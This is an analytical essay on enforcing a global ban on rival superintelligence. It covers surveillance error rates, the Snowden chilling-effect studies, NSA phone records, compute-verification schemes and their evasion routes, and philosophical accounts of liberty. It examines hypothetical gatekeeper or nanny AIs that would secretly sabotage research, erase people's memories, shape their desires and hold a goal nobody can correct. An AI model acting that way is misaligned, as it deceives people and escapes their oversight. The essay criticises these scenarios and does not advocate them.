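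No technical study can tell governments how much risk to accept. War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, makes this point using the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI could similarly settle for banning only large training runs, but a superintelligence built without one would be just as dangerous.

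### Wrongly suspecting innocent people

An enforcer could look for the people behind a project as well as its chips. Suppose 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting to build a rival, and a test flags all of them but also one in every 1,000 innocent people. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, or 8,000 for every plotter. Scher and colleagues estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, so using the test might be little better than suspecting all of them.

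For the test to flag only 100 innocent people per plotter, it could flag at most 100,000 innocent people in total, or 1 in 80,000. A list of the 70,000 or so people who attend the top AI conferences would meet that limit if it included every plotter. It would be hard to catch plotters who don't look like experts without also flagging millions of people like them.

Requiring a second test wrongly flags fewer people but lets more plotters through. Suppose the enforcer retests everyone the first test flags, and each test catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 1,000. If the errors are independent, only about 8,000 of 8 billion innocent people would be flagged by both tests, but 190 of 1,000 plotters would escape at least one. If each of those 190 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each year, the yearly chance that at least one succeeds is about 17%. An enforcer that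 wants to spare the innocent therefore needs another way to stop the plotters it misses, such as control of the chips.

### What superhuman inference could add

A superintelligent enforcer would do best where the necessary information exists but nobody has put it together. Comparing the Bangkok company's orders with its electricity supply was simple, and a machine could make the same comparison for every buyer in the world every day. It could also have asked about a strange building in the Syrian desert as soon as construction began, and sent someone to look.

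The enforcer would do less well at picking out individual plotters. If one person in 8 million is a plotter, the evidence against someone must be about 8 million times more common among plotters than among other people to make guilt as likely as innocence. Seven independent clues, each ten times more common among plotters, would be just enough, but the clues overlap. Somebody who knows how to train AI systems probably also reads the research, knows other researchers and has bought advanced chips. Two or three such clues would mostly identify AI researchers, and more clues of the same kind would help little in finding which ones are plotting. To learn that, the enforcer would need to know what they say in private or what their computers are doing.

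An enforcer can make up for some of this ignorance with random checks. There may be as many as 30,000 data centres drawing more than 0.1 megawatts, the power used by 100 H100s. If inspectors visited one in 20 at random each month, they would make 1,500 visits a month and have about a 46% chance of visiting a particular site within a year. An enforcer could improve on this with more inspectors, or with sensors in every site, without needing superhuman judgement. But random checks of known data centres would still miss chips in other buildings, and a project that took a month would usually be over before the inspectors came.

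People hiding a project would have AI too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* models AI as steadily improving states' ability to conceal nuclear work, while detection improves in occasional steps. Assuming a 5% chance of a covert attempt each year, the model puts the risk of a successful breakout over ten years at 26% if AI progress is limited and 40% if it is faster. These results depend on assumed growth rates, some of which are based on how fast computer chips improve rather than on evidence about concealment. The study's summary at the Belfer Center warns that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that help with hiding.

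If the enforcer were a superintelligence and everyone else had weaker tools, the contest would favor the enforcer more. It could probably see through most attempts to deceive it, but only where it had records or sensors to work from.

### Settlements beyond Earth

Signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Mars to Earth, so an enforcer on Earth could watch a Mars colony almost as closely as a distant city. It would also need some way to act already in place on Mars, because a ship would take months to arrive.

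If a settlement orbited another star ten light years away, an enforcer on Earth would see everything there ten years late, and an order to intervene would take ten more years to arrive. The enforcer could stop only projects that took more than 20 years from the first visible sign to completion. Even for the nearest star, a signal's round trip takes more than eight years, several times as long as companies now need to build a large data centre.

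Distant settlements would need local enforcers, which could also fail. If 1,000 settlements each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of letting a rival through in any year, the chance that none would do so in a decade is about 37%. Earth might not learn of a failure for many years.

Distance would also give some protection. A rival ten light years away could not reach Earth in less than ten years. If it travelled at half the speed of light, people on Earth would see it leave ten years before it arrived. At 99% of the speed of light, they would have about five weeks of warning.

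Space settlers would be easiest to check before they left, when inspectors could examine the whole ship. But they would take their knowledge with them, and their descendants could build chip factories. To prevent a rival, the enforcer would have to forbid them to leave or send a guard that nobody on Earth could correct in time.

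## What being watched does to people, and whether watching can be kept narrow

An enforcer that can't tell plotters from other people has to collect information about many people who have done nothing wrong, and some of them may change what they read, say or study because of it. Lawyers call this a chilling effect. It is hard to measure because researchers have to work out what people would have done if nobody had been watching. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer wrote in 1978 that the idea's assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". In February 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to government surveillance partly because it found the challengers' fears of being watched too speculative.

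Four months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how much phone and internet data the agency was collecting. The agency had been doing this for years, but millions of people learned about it within a few weeks, so researchers could compare their behaviour before and after. These comparisons measure the effect of finding out about surveillance, which may differ from the effect of living with it.

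### Reading about terrorism

In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles. He chose them from the words under "terrorism" in a list that the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The list includes "dirty bomb" and "jihad", but also "Nigeria" and "recruitment". The articles had about 2.8 million views a month before June 2013 and 2.2 million afterwards, a fall of about 19%.

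To allow for trends, Penney fitted one line to monthly views before June 2013 and another to those after it, then measured the drop between them. The drop was over 30% of May's views, but fighting between Israel and Hamas had sent huge numbers of readers to the Hamas article in two of the months. Without that article, the drop was just under 25%, and views went from rising by about 41,000 a month to falling by about 26,000 a month.

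Total traffic to English Wikipedia also fell by about 15% that June, so Penney attributes roughly 10 percentage points to the revelations. He also compared the 30 most sensitive articles, whose traffic fell 26%, with two less sensitive groups. Traffic fell 19% for articles about security agencies and 2% for articles about infrastructure such as bridges. The extra fall for the sensitive articles could therefore be 7 or 24 percentage points, depending on which group is the better comparison.

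The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably sent people to articles about terrorism, which would make the fall in June look larger. The evidence that the effect lasted depends on leaving out the Hamas article. With it included, the trend did not change significantly. Penney's data ended in August 2014, and he could not tell where readers lived or whether they had found the same information elsewhere.

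Penney also asked 415 people to rate each topic from 1 to 5. The average was 1.95 for how likely they were to get into trouble for reading about it, and 2.62 for how likely they were to avoid it if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. Some people apparently expected to avoid a topic without expecting any punishment.

### Searching and speaking

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries using Google Trends, which measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, not the number of searches. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was. An early version of the paper reported that searches fell roughly 10% for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Penney, citing a later version, puts the drop at 5%. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling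 Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, he also noted that searches returned to normal after a few months.

Newspapers made the result sound much larger than it was. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration", but accepted that there was a small, definite change. Even that surprised some people, and Tucker wrote in a note that Wittes (2014) published in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* that there were many reasons to expect no change. According to Priceonomics, Americans did not cut back on personally sensitive searches such as "gender reassignment", though people in other countries did.

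A 5% fall could mean that everyone searched slightly less, or that one person in 20 stopped completely. Both studies used totals, so they can't show which happened. The difference matters a great deal if the people who stop are journalists, activists or researchers.

Media researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some of her 255 participants that the government might be monitoring what they did online, then showed all of them an invented Facebook post about American air strikes on the Islamic State. She asked how willing they would be to respond, and whether they thought most Americans shared their opinion. Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media* explains that the experiment built on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people keep quiet when they think most others disagree with them.

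In one experiment, a reminder of government surveillance affected people who thought surveillance was necessary and believed they had nothing to hide. They became more likely to say they would speak up when they expected agreement, and less likely when they didn't. Quartz's *Research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* notes that the sample was small. The experiment also covered only one topic and relied on what people said they would do. If the result holds more widely, public support for an enforcer would not show that its surveillance leaves debate unaffected, because its supporters might be the people whose behavior changes most.

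PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed 520 American writers in 2013, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a topic because of surveillance. Writers worried about surveillance may have been more likely to respond. *The chilling effects of digital dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) describes the evidence on such effects as limited. It suggests that each new surveillance scandal might reduce free communication a little further, which a study of a single scandal would miss.

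The best evidence about living under surveillance for decades comes from East Germany, where the secret police, the Stasi, recruited neighbours and colleagues as informers. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared adjacent counties in different districts, because some district offices recruited more informers than others. Years after the state collapsed, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted each other less and earned less. But the Stasi also blackmailed people and ruined their careers, so the study can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being persecuted.

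### Who would be chilled by a ban on rivals

Few people read about how to train AI systems, so a ban on building a superintelligence would probably have little effect on what most people read. People whose work is close to the banned subject would have more reason to worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 65,000 people attend the top AI conferences but don't work at the leading companies. If a tenth of them dropped lawful research to avoid suspicion, the ban would drive 6,500 people away from permitted work, more than the roughly 5,000 company staff it mainly aims to stop.

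Whether clearer rules would help depends on what causes the chilling effect. Schauer thought it came mainly from uncertainty about what the law forbids. If he was right, a fixed limit on computing power would cause much less of it than a ban on research that "materially advances" a superintelligence. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove thinks people also fear embarrassment, leaks and being labelled deviant, which a clear law would not prevent. Penney finds Solove's explanation more convincing for Wikipedia, since there was little sign of anyone being punished for reading it. AI researchers under a ban could go to prison for breaking it, so Schauer's explanation probably matters more for them.

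### The telephone-records programme

People might also fear that an enforcer will use the information it collects for other purposes. The NSA's collection of Americans' telephone records shows how far a surveillance power can expand while its official purpose stays the same.

The programme began after the attacks of September 2001. From 2006 a secret court authorised it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that nearly all call records were relevant because the useful ones were somewhere among them. The NSA collected the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what people said, and kept the records for five years.

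Analysts could search the records only by starting from a number they had good reason to link to terrorism. They could then look at everyone that number had contacted, those people's contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government agency, calculated that if each number has 75 contacts, three steps reach about 420,000 numbers. Analysts started from around 300 numbers in 2012, so their searches could have returned records involving over 120 million.

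The NSA also broke the rule about starting numbers. In 2009 it told the court that it had been checking new records every day against an alert list of 17,835 numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard.

The oversight board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of the board's five members recommended ending the programme. Congress replaced it in 2015 with a narrower version, which the NSA shut down in 2019 after phone companies had sent it records it had no right to receive.

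An enforcer looking for rivals could easily repeat the argument about relevance, since any purchase or message might help to reveal a project. It would also be hard to know whether its searches were useful, because attempts to build a superintelligence might be so rare that a good system and a useless one would both find none in ten years.

The court had approved the programme repeatedly, and some members of Congress knew about it, but the government narrowed it only after Snowden told the public. An enforcer that could erase files and memories, as Tegmark's gatekeeper can, might make such a leak impossible.

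### Restrictions on nuclear research

Restrictions on nuclear research began informally when, as Bostrom recounts, the physicist Leo Szilard asked a few colleagues not to publish work on chain reactions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 imposed the secrecy that the treaty's drafters cite as a precedent, and it also gave the government control of nuclear materials for both power stations and bombs.

In this case the government later gave up some control. From 1954 Congress let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and officials released large amounts of information about nuclear power. Universities could teach nuclear physics throughout. The restriction on weapons designs has lasted about 80 years without growing into a general ban on physics. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to restrict only some kinds of AI research.

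In 1949 Congress extended mandatory FBI investigations to anyone who received a research fellowship from the Atomic Energy Commission, including students whose work was not secret. In 1954 the commission took away the security clearance of Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The charges against him included his opposition to developing the hydrogen bomb. The government cancelled that decision in 2022 and admitted the process had been flawed.

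Oppenheimer's case is a warning about the draft treaty's monitoring of AI researchers. The careers of some of the people best able to criticise the treaty's limits would depend on the officials monitoring them. This could silence them even if the monitoring covered only AI.

### Checking more while revealing less

All these cases involved agencies that collected information first and promised to use only some of it. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk, *The Future of Surveillance*, that better technology could let authorities check more while learning less. A police officer who searches a bag for explosives sees everything in it, including medicines and letters. A trained dog signals only whether it smells explosives, so the officer doesn't need to open the bags it doesn't flag.

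Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), including Garfinkel, develop this idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. They ask who should learn what, and divide the problem into five parts:

- protecting the information that goes into a check;
- limiting what anyone can infer from the result;
- making sure the information that goes in is genuine;
- making sure the result is correct;
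- deciding who can change the rules or ask a new question.

A dog does well on the first two but badly on the fourth, because a handler can prompt it to bark and nobody can inspect its reasoning.

Keeping surveillance narrow is harder than it looks because short answers add up. Twenty yes-or-no answers can be enough to pick out one company from a million, and 33 can be enough to pick out one person from eight billion. An inspector who can ask unlimited narrow questions can eventually learn almost anything, so somebody has to limit the number of questions as well as their scope.

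### How an inspector could check a data centre

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100 chips and the rule forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The inspector wants to know whether the company has kept the rule. The company doesn't want to reveal its models, its data or its customers' messages. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. A simplified version would work as follows:

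1. As it works, each chip computes a "hash" of what it is doing, a short string of digits that acts as a fingerprint. Any change to the work would change the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the work from it. The chip signs the hash with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it to the inspector.
2. At the end of the year, the company lists every job it ran and how many chip-hours each one used. It keeps the detailed records itself. The inspector uses the list to check that no training job went over the limit.
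3. The inspector chooses some chip-hours at random. The company loads the records for those hours onto a sealed computer in its own building, which experts from both sides have examined.
4. The sealed computer checks that the records match the hashes, reruns the work, and checks that it belongs to the job on the list. It then reports only "yes" or "no".

The company must commit to the hashes before it knows which hours the inspector will choose. If it trained a forbidden model, some of its records would be missing or would not match the hashes, and it could only hope that the inspector chose other hours.

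The inspector would need few samples. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy all 10,000 chips for about 28 hours, or 0.32% of a year. A single randomly chosen chip-hour would fall outside the run 99.68% of the time, but 1,450 of them would all fall outside it only about 1% of the time. Those 1,450 are fewer than two in every 100,000 of the site's nearly 88 million chip-hours a year. The inspector would learn the size of each job and whether the sample matched, but nothing about what the models could do or what customers had asked them.

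Rerunning a calculation to check it may not give an exact match, because chips round their arithmetic in slightly different ways, and a cheat could exploit whatever margin the inspector allows. A company could also disguise one large job as many small ones, so the sealed computer would have to check whether any job continued another. Someone might extract the secret key from a chip. A "zero-knowledge proof", which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, can replace the sealed computer, but producing one for a large AI model takes vastly more computing power than the original job.

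The method works because the rule is about a quantity that chips can measure. No similar test exists for whether a scientist's idea brings people closer to a superintelligence. Someone would have to read the idea to judge it, and would then know it. Research monitoring would therefore be much harder to keep narrow than chip monitoring, even though the treaty depends on both.

The check also covers only chips that the inspector knows about. If home computers became powerful enough to train a rival, the enforcer would have to put a device that runs a similar check in every home. Even if each device reported only violations, people could not remove it or switch it off.

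### A watcher that reports only violations

A machine that reported only violations and kept no other records would avoid some of the worst harms of human surveillance, such as gossip, blackmail and employers learning of an embarrassing medical search. It also wouldn't turn friends into informers, a practice that probably contributed to East Germans' loss of trust in each other. Bostrom's freedom tag would protect people much less, because human officers could watch the recordings.

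The studies of the Snowden revelations are relevant to such a machine because computers did nearly all of the NSA's collecting, and a Wikipedia reader had very little chance of attracting a human analyst's attention. Some readers seem to have changed their behaviour anyway. They may have feared that an analyst would look later. A machine that deleted everything unrelated to a rival superintelligence would prevent that, but this would reassure only people who believed that the data was deleted.

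Experiments comparing human and machine watchers have had mixed results. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021), Raveendhran and Fast found that people accepted tracking more readily when only a machine did it, because they felt less judged. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), Schlund and Zitek found that people felt less in control when an AI monitored their work than when a person did, and criticised the monitoring more. The results may differ because the AI in the second set of experiments was evaluating people's performance. A gatekeeper would evaluate only whether someone was building a rival, so most people might react as they did in the first set.

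Being watched might affect AI researchers because the gatekeeper would be judging their work. Tegmark's version would make this worse by secretly sabotaging projects. A scientist who lost a file or forgot a promising idea could never be sure it was an accident. Some would probably avoid whole areas of research to escape that doubt, including areas the gatekeeper would have left alone.

The gatekeeper could reduce this uncertainty by telling researchers in advance whether it would allow a project, and by not punishing them for asking. This would help people who want to obey, but a long series of answers would also show anyone who wants to evade the rules roughly where the dangerous methods lie.

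Secret surveillance would have no chilling effect while it stayed secret, because people can't react to a watcher they don't know about. But they also couldn't consent to it or challenge its mistakes, and discovering it would be a much greater shock than Snowden's revelations. Even people who were told about the gatekeeper would have to trust that it reported only violations, because they couldn't take it apart as they could the sealed computer in a data centre.

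Behaviour might eventually return to normal, as searches apparently did within a few months of the Snowden revelations. After several generations of surveillance, though, it would be hard to tell whether people had stopped worrying or had stopped thinking about the subjects that once worried them, because researchers could no longer compare them with people who had grown up unwatched.

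## Whether people under such enforcement still govern themselves

Whether people under such enforcement still govern themselves depends partly on what self-government is, and philosophers disagree about that. Some look at how much other people interfere with you, some at how many worthwhile choices you have, some at whether anyone could interfere if they wanted to, and some at whether you belong to a community that makes its own rules. People can lose control of their own affairs even if they stop worrying about being watched, but they can keep it under strict rules if the rules are their own.

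### Four accounts of self-determination

Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969) describes "negative" liberty as the area in which a person can act without interference from other people. A wider area means more freedom, whoever is in charge, so Berlin argues that a liberal-minded despot could leave people more of this freedom than a democracy would. He counts an obstacle as a loss of liberty only if human beings are responsible for it, so being unable to jump ten feet into the air doesn't make someone unfree. A gatekeeper isn't human, but people would have built it, so its interference would presumably count.

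Joseph Raz was more concerned with whether people can shape their own lives. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to last the rest of his life. The man can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but he can't make much of a life out of those choices. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises Raz's view that autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence, which mostly means not being coerced or manipulated by other people. Someone can lose many options and still have an adequate range.

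Philip Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, thinks Berlin leaves out the power others hold over your choices. If every door in front of you is open but a doorkeeper could shut any of them whenever he liked, you can go where you want only because he lets you. Pettit says you aren't free, even if he never shuts a door. He understands freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the example of a slave whose master interferes with him less and less as he learns to stay on the master's good side. It would be odd to say that the slave is becoming freer.

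The remaining account is about communities. In a 1962 television interview, included on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, Berlin described a second sense of freedom, in which people are free if the source of authority lies in them or in their community. How much control they live under matters much less. Michael Walzer applies a similar idea to countries in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argues that a people that struggles for free institutions and fails is still self-determining, but a people that gets them through a neighbour's invasion is not.

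Non-domination and collective authorship are easy to confuse, but a community that writes its own rules can still let some of its members be dominated. For example, it could vote to give its police unchecked power over a minority.

### A secret gatekeeper

Suppose a gatekeeper has been running for years without anyone knowing, and it sabotages the work of 100 people each decade. In a population of eight billion, someone who lives to 80 has about a one in ten million chance of ever being targeted. If freedom is measured by how much the gatekeeper interferes, nearly everyone is as free as before. They can speak, travel, vote and do almost any kind of research.

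In Pettit's terms, the gatekeeper dominates everyone, including the people it never interferes with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar argument that Joseph Priestley made in 1769 about the American colonies, which Britain governed lightly. Priestley wrote that the power that could make the colonists pay one penny could also make them pay their last. Likewise, a gatekeeper that can erase one scientist's memories can erase anyone's.

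Memory erasure is the best test of the four accounts. If a researcher spent a month developing a dangerous training method, the gatekeeper could lock her laboratory and tell her why. It could also erase the month from her files and her memory, so that she returned to her old work unaware that anything had happened. She would lose the same project either way, so if we measure only what she is free to do, the two interventions are about equally bad, and the second might upset her less.

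Raz's conditions help explain why the erasure is worse. The researcher still has plenty of options, but she chooses between them with a mind that someone else has altered, so she has lost some of her independence. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as a way of hindering their choices, and she no longer knows that her method works. Berlin would object too, regardless of how much the researcher is still free to do. Explaining Kant's view of human beings, he writes that lying to people, even for their own benefit, treats them as "sub-human", as if their purposes mattered less than the liar's.

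The erasure also deprives everyone else of the chance to object if the gatekeeper made a mistake, because nobody remembers what happened. If the gatekeeper had locked the laboratory instead, the researcher could have argued that her method was harmless, and other people could have decided whether they agreed.

Tegmark's gatekeeper would begin more gently, by spreading ideas that make people less interested in superintelligence. Berlin rejects the definition of freedom as merely being able to do what you want, under which changing what people want would not make them less free. Pettit points out that, under this definition, a prisoner who wants to escape could free himself by learning to enjoy prison.

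The "protector god" in another of Tegmark's scenarios has the same problem. Conn writes that it intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their destiny. But that feeling would be false whenever the machine decided the outcome.

### A gatekeeper that everyone knows about

If the gatekeeper's builders told people about it, much of the deception would end, but the domination might not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers define unchecked power in two main ways. Under the first, power is checked if effective rules, procedures or goals that everyone knows about reliably control it, so a gatekeeper might pass if it had one public goal and couldn't depart from it. Under the second, power is checked only if the people subject to it control it, directly or indirectly, so a gatekeeper would fail unless people could give it instructions.

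A public goal might not be enough even under the more lenient definition. The encyclopedia points out that an exceptionally kind master is still a master, and that the aim should be to make him less of a master rather than a better person. A gatekeeper's goal resembles a law because it is public and the gatekeeper is supposed to be unable to set it aside. But it also resembles a kind master's good character because nothing outside the gatekeeper enforces it. The second resemblance seems more important, because if the builders had made a mistake in the goal, people would have no court that could overrule the gatekeeper.

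A gatekeeper could at least be less secretive. It could publish the number of projects it stops each year and explain its reasons to the people involved, while keeping some of its detection methods secret, as police forces do. But researchers who know why it stopped them would still know how to build what it stopped. They could try again or teach somebody else, so the gatekeeper would have to keep watching them. An honest gatekeeper might therefore need more surveillance than one that erases memories.

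### Watching everyone

Suppose a country votes to make everyone wear something like Bostrom's freedom tag, which records what the wearer sees and does. The vote is fair, and judges supervise the officials who can view the recordings.

Even if the law forbade only building a superintelligence, enforcing it would change other activities. Pettit thinks attaching a drawback to an option replaces it with a different one. Talking to a friend in private, for example, becomes talking to a friend on the record. Raz's adequate range of options would shrink for people whose choices depend on privacy, such as a journalist meeting a source or a worker considering forming a union. Berlin thinks the sense of privacy grew out of negative liberty, and says its decline would mean "the death of a civilization".

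The answer is less definite under the non-domination view. If courts really control the recordings, officials can't use them as they please. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical community that regulates people's lives in minute detail, but always by known rules that nobody can bend. Its members would be largely free from unchecked power but would have hardly any choices of their own. Most people wouldn't want to live there, which suggests that non-interference has value even without domination.

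The tags are easiest to reconcile with self-government if it means collective authorship of the laws, because the people chose the tags. Berlin said in the 1962 interview that someone who thinks of freedom this way won't mind how much of their life is "pried into", as long as the people in charge understand their interests. He named the Soviet Union as a state that seemed to take this view. But authorship also depends on people being able to organise against a law after it passes. If the tags make them afraid to do that, the original vote becomes less reliable evidence of what they want over time.

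### Open controls on chips and research

The MIRI agreement would close few options for most people, and those it would close, such as owning 17 H100s, are ones they have never wanted. Berlin would still count this as a loss of freedom, because he measures freedom by how many options people have, whether or not they want to use them. The loss would be small for nearly everyone but large for several thousand AI researchers, who would have to give up the work they trained for.

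Raz's account is even more favourable to the agreement. His 1986 chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* connects autonomy with the principle that the law should coerce people only to prevent harm, and the ban is meant to prevent harm. Raz also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. If building a superintelligence would recklessly endanger everyone, losing the chance to build one takes away nothing of value.

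*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* calls Raz's dismissal of bad options too strong, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. Few people could need the option of risking everyone's life, so this objection matters more for related research that the ban might also restrict. A scientist who never intends to build a superintelligence might reasonably want to study how minds learn.

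Scher and colleagues expect that the ban may eventually have to cover other approaches to AI if they seem likely to lead to a superintelligence. They hope it will do very little damage outside AI, though they accept that it may have to be somewhat broad within the field. If Byrnes is right that a brain-based method could train a dangerous system on one graphics card, officials would have a reason to restrict parts of neuroscience. That would affect people who study memory loss or childhood learning. These researchers would probably still have an adequate range of careers, but the public would lose some of what they might have discovered.

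Whether the agreement dominates people depends on where they live. In a democracy, the inspectors could be one more public agency. Pettit prefers that some officials, such as judges and statisticians, be appointed rather than elected, as long as they have a clear task and work in the open. Limits on chips are easy to state and check, so the inspectors could work the same way. The research ban would leave officials much more discretion.

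People outside the United States and China, nearly four-fifths of the world's population, would live under limits that their governments could not veto. Staying out of the agreement would not help them, since members could still attack a project on their territory. They would be like a lightly governed colony. Pettit argues that peoples, like individuals, should be free from domination by each other.

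The table summarises how the three enforcers do on each account.

| Account | Secret gatekeeper | Tags on everyone, approved by vote | Open controls on chips and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Almost no loss for most people | Large loss of private life | Small loss for most people, large for some researchers |
| Adequate options | Enough options, but its targets lose independence | Fewer choices that depend on privacy | Enough, unless the research ban widens a lot |
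| Non-domination | Dominates everyone | Depends on who controls the recordings | Acceptable where courts and voters can check inspectors, but not for countries without a veto |
| Collective authorship | Fails | Passes at first, then weakens if people fear to object | Passes for countries that help write the rules |

### The comparison with government

People who favour an enforcer can point out that governments already forbid many dangerous things. No country lets its citizens keep nuclear weapons at home, and few people think this stops those citizens from governing themselves. Pettit gives a reason when he limits the basic liberties he wants to protect to choices everyone can make at the same time. Nobody has a basic liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like, because people can't all do that at once. If one badly made superintelligence could kill everybody, building a superintelligence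 isn't a choice everyone could safely have either.

This supports the ban more than it supports any particular enforcer. Governments can keep nuclear weapons out of private hands without watching people at home, but they might not be able to do the same with superintelligence if ordinary computers were enough to build one.

Robert Nozick was suspicious of government, and *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) asks whether a state could arise without violating anyone's rights. He argues that it could, roughly as follows:

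1. People without a government pay private agencies to protect them and to punish anyone who wrongs them.
2. One agency, or a group of them working together, comes to dominate an area because customers want the strongest protection.
3. A few people there still enforce their own rights. The agency forbids them to use unreliable methods on its customers, since they might punish somebody innocent.
4. This leaves those people less able to defend themselves, so the agency has to compensate them. The cheapest way is usually to protect them as well.

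The agency has become a minimal state. It protects everyone in the area and decides who may use force there, but does little else. A gatekeeper would be even narrower, protecting people against only one danger.

Nozick's principle of compensation would apply to an enforcer. He thinks that people who forbid an epileptic to drive, in order to protect themselves, must make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they forbid to play Russian roulette on others, because that isn't an ordinary and important part of anyone's life. Building a superintelligence is more like the roulette, but owning 50 chips or studying training methods is more like driving, so an enforcer that stopped people from doing either would owe them something. MIRI's proposals include remote access to computers and funded jobs for former AI developers. A secret gatekeeper couldn't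 tell the people it stopped what it was compensating them for.

Nozick's argument also depends on the agency gaining its power through customers' choices, without anyone setting out to create a state. A company that switched on a gatekeeper without asking anyone would not meet that condition. Pettit says that a state doesn't dominate people just by being inescapable, because no person or organisation created the worldwide system of states or keeps it in existence. But a gatekeeper would be inescapable because particular people had decided to make it so.

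Goertzel compares his AI nanny to government, calling both "odious" but necessary, given what people are like. He writes that Stone Age people didn't need government because there were few of them and they had few dangerous technologies. Later technologies made government both necessary and possible, and he thinks the same will happen with a nanny. He also quotes Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government except for all the others. But democracy is better than the others in large part because voters can dismiss a bad government, and Goertzel's nanny would stay in power for 200 years whatever they thought of it.

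Parents also have great unchecked power over their children, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics of non-domination use this to argue that domination isn't always bad. Someone might defend Goertzel's nanny in the same way. The defence works for children because they can't yet look after themselves and will eventually grow up, but most of the people under the nanny would be adults. Berlin quotes Kant's view that paternalism is "the greatest despotism imaginable".

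### A ruler nobody can remove

A state strong enough to protect people from each other is also strong enough to dominate them. Pettit thinks citizens can prevent this if they have three kinds of control. They discipline the government through the rule of law and the division of powers, they contest its decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, and they choose who holds office. They then pass what he calls the tough-luck test, which means that when a law goes against them, they can put it down to bad luck rather than to a hostile or indifferent government.

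People under the MIRI agreement could have all three kinds of control if their own government allowed them. A researcher could sue an inspector, a newspaper could investigate, and voters could replace the ministers responsible. People under a gatekeeper could still use these controls on their own government, but the gatekeeper would not have to respond.

Governments also depend on the people who work for them. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched against the East German government in Leipzig. The authorities had assembled a large force but did not attack the marchers, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. East Germany had watched its citizens more closely than almost any other state, but it still needed police and soldiers to act on what it knew. A gatekeeper would not need people to act for it. Pettit writes that the law can't protect freedom unless people are brave and defiant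 enough to assert their rights. Under a gatekeeper, people's bravery would not affect the one decision it had taken from them.

A supporter could answer that people would lose only one decision, whether to build a rival superintelligence. They would still run their schools, courts and economies, which is more than many people can do now. That is a good reply if the gatekeeper keeps to its goal of preventing a rival. But stopping a rival anywhere requires the ability to interfere almost anywhere, so only that goal would keep the gatekeeper from deciding everything else.

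Goertzel considers whether the builders of an AI nanny might secretly instruct it to obey only them. He thinks an open, international and democratic project would make this less likely. He also suggests that the builders would be afraid to try, because people who suspected them would probably capture and torture them to get the password. The first answer is sensible, but people who had to rely on the threat of torture to restrain the builders would hardly be governing themselves.

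The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who gives a friend the keys to her alcohol cupboard but stays in control because she can get them back with a day's notice. People could never take back control in this way from a gatekeeper AI whose goal resists change.

### Closing off part of the future

Even a ban with an ideal enforcer would prevent people from having whatever only a superintelligence could give them. This would make them less self-governing on Berlin's account, because someone has removed an option, but not on Raz's, which requires only an adequate range of options. People have lived full lives without a superintelligence.

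Wall thinks we should ask whether people have the best range of options, not just an adequate one. By that standard, the loss is larger, since the best range might include new cures or life in other solar systems. But Wall also thinks the conditions for autonomy have a conservative side, which is in tension with welcoming every technological change. A superintelligence that did everything better than people could leave them with fewer things worth doing.

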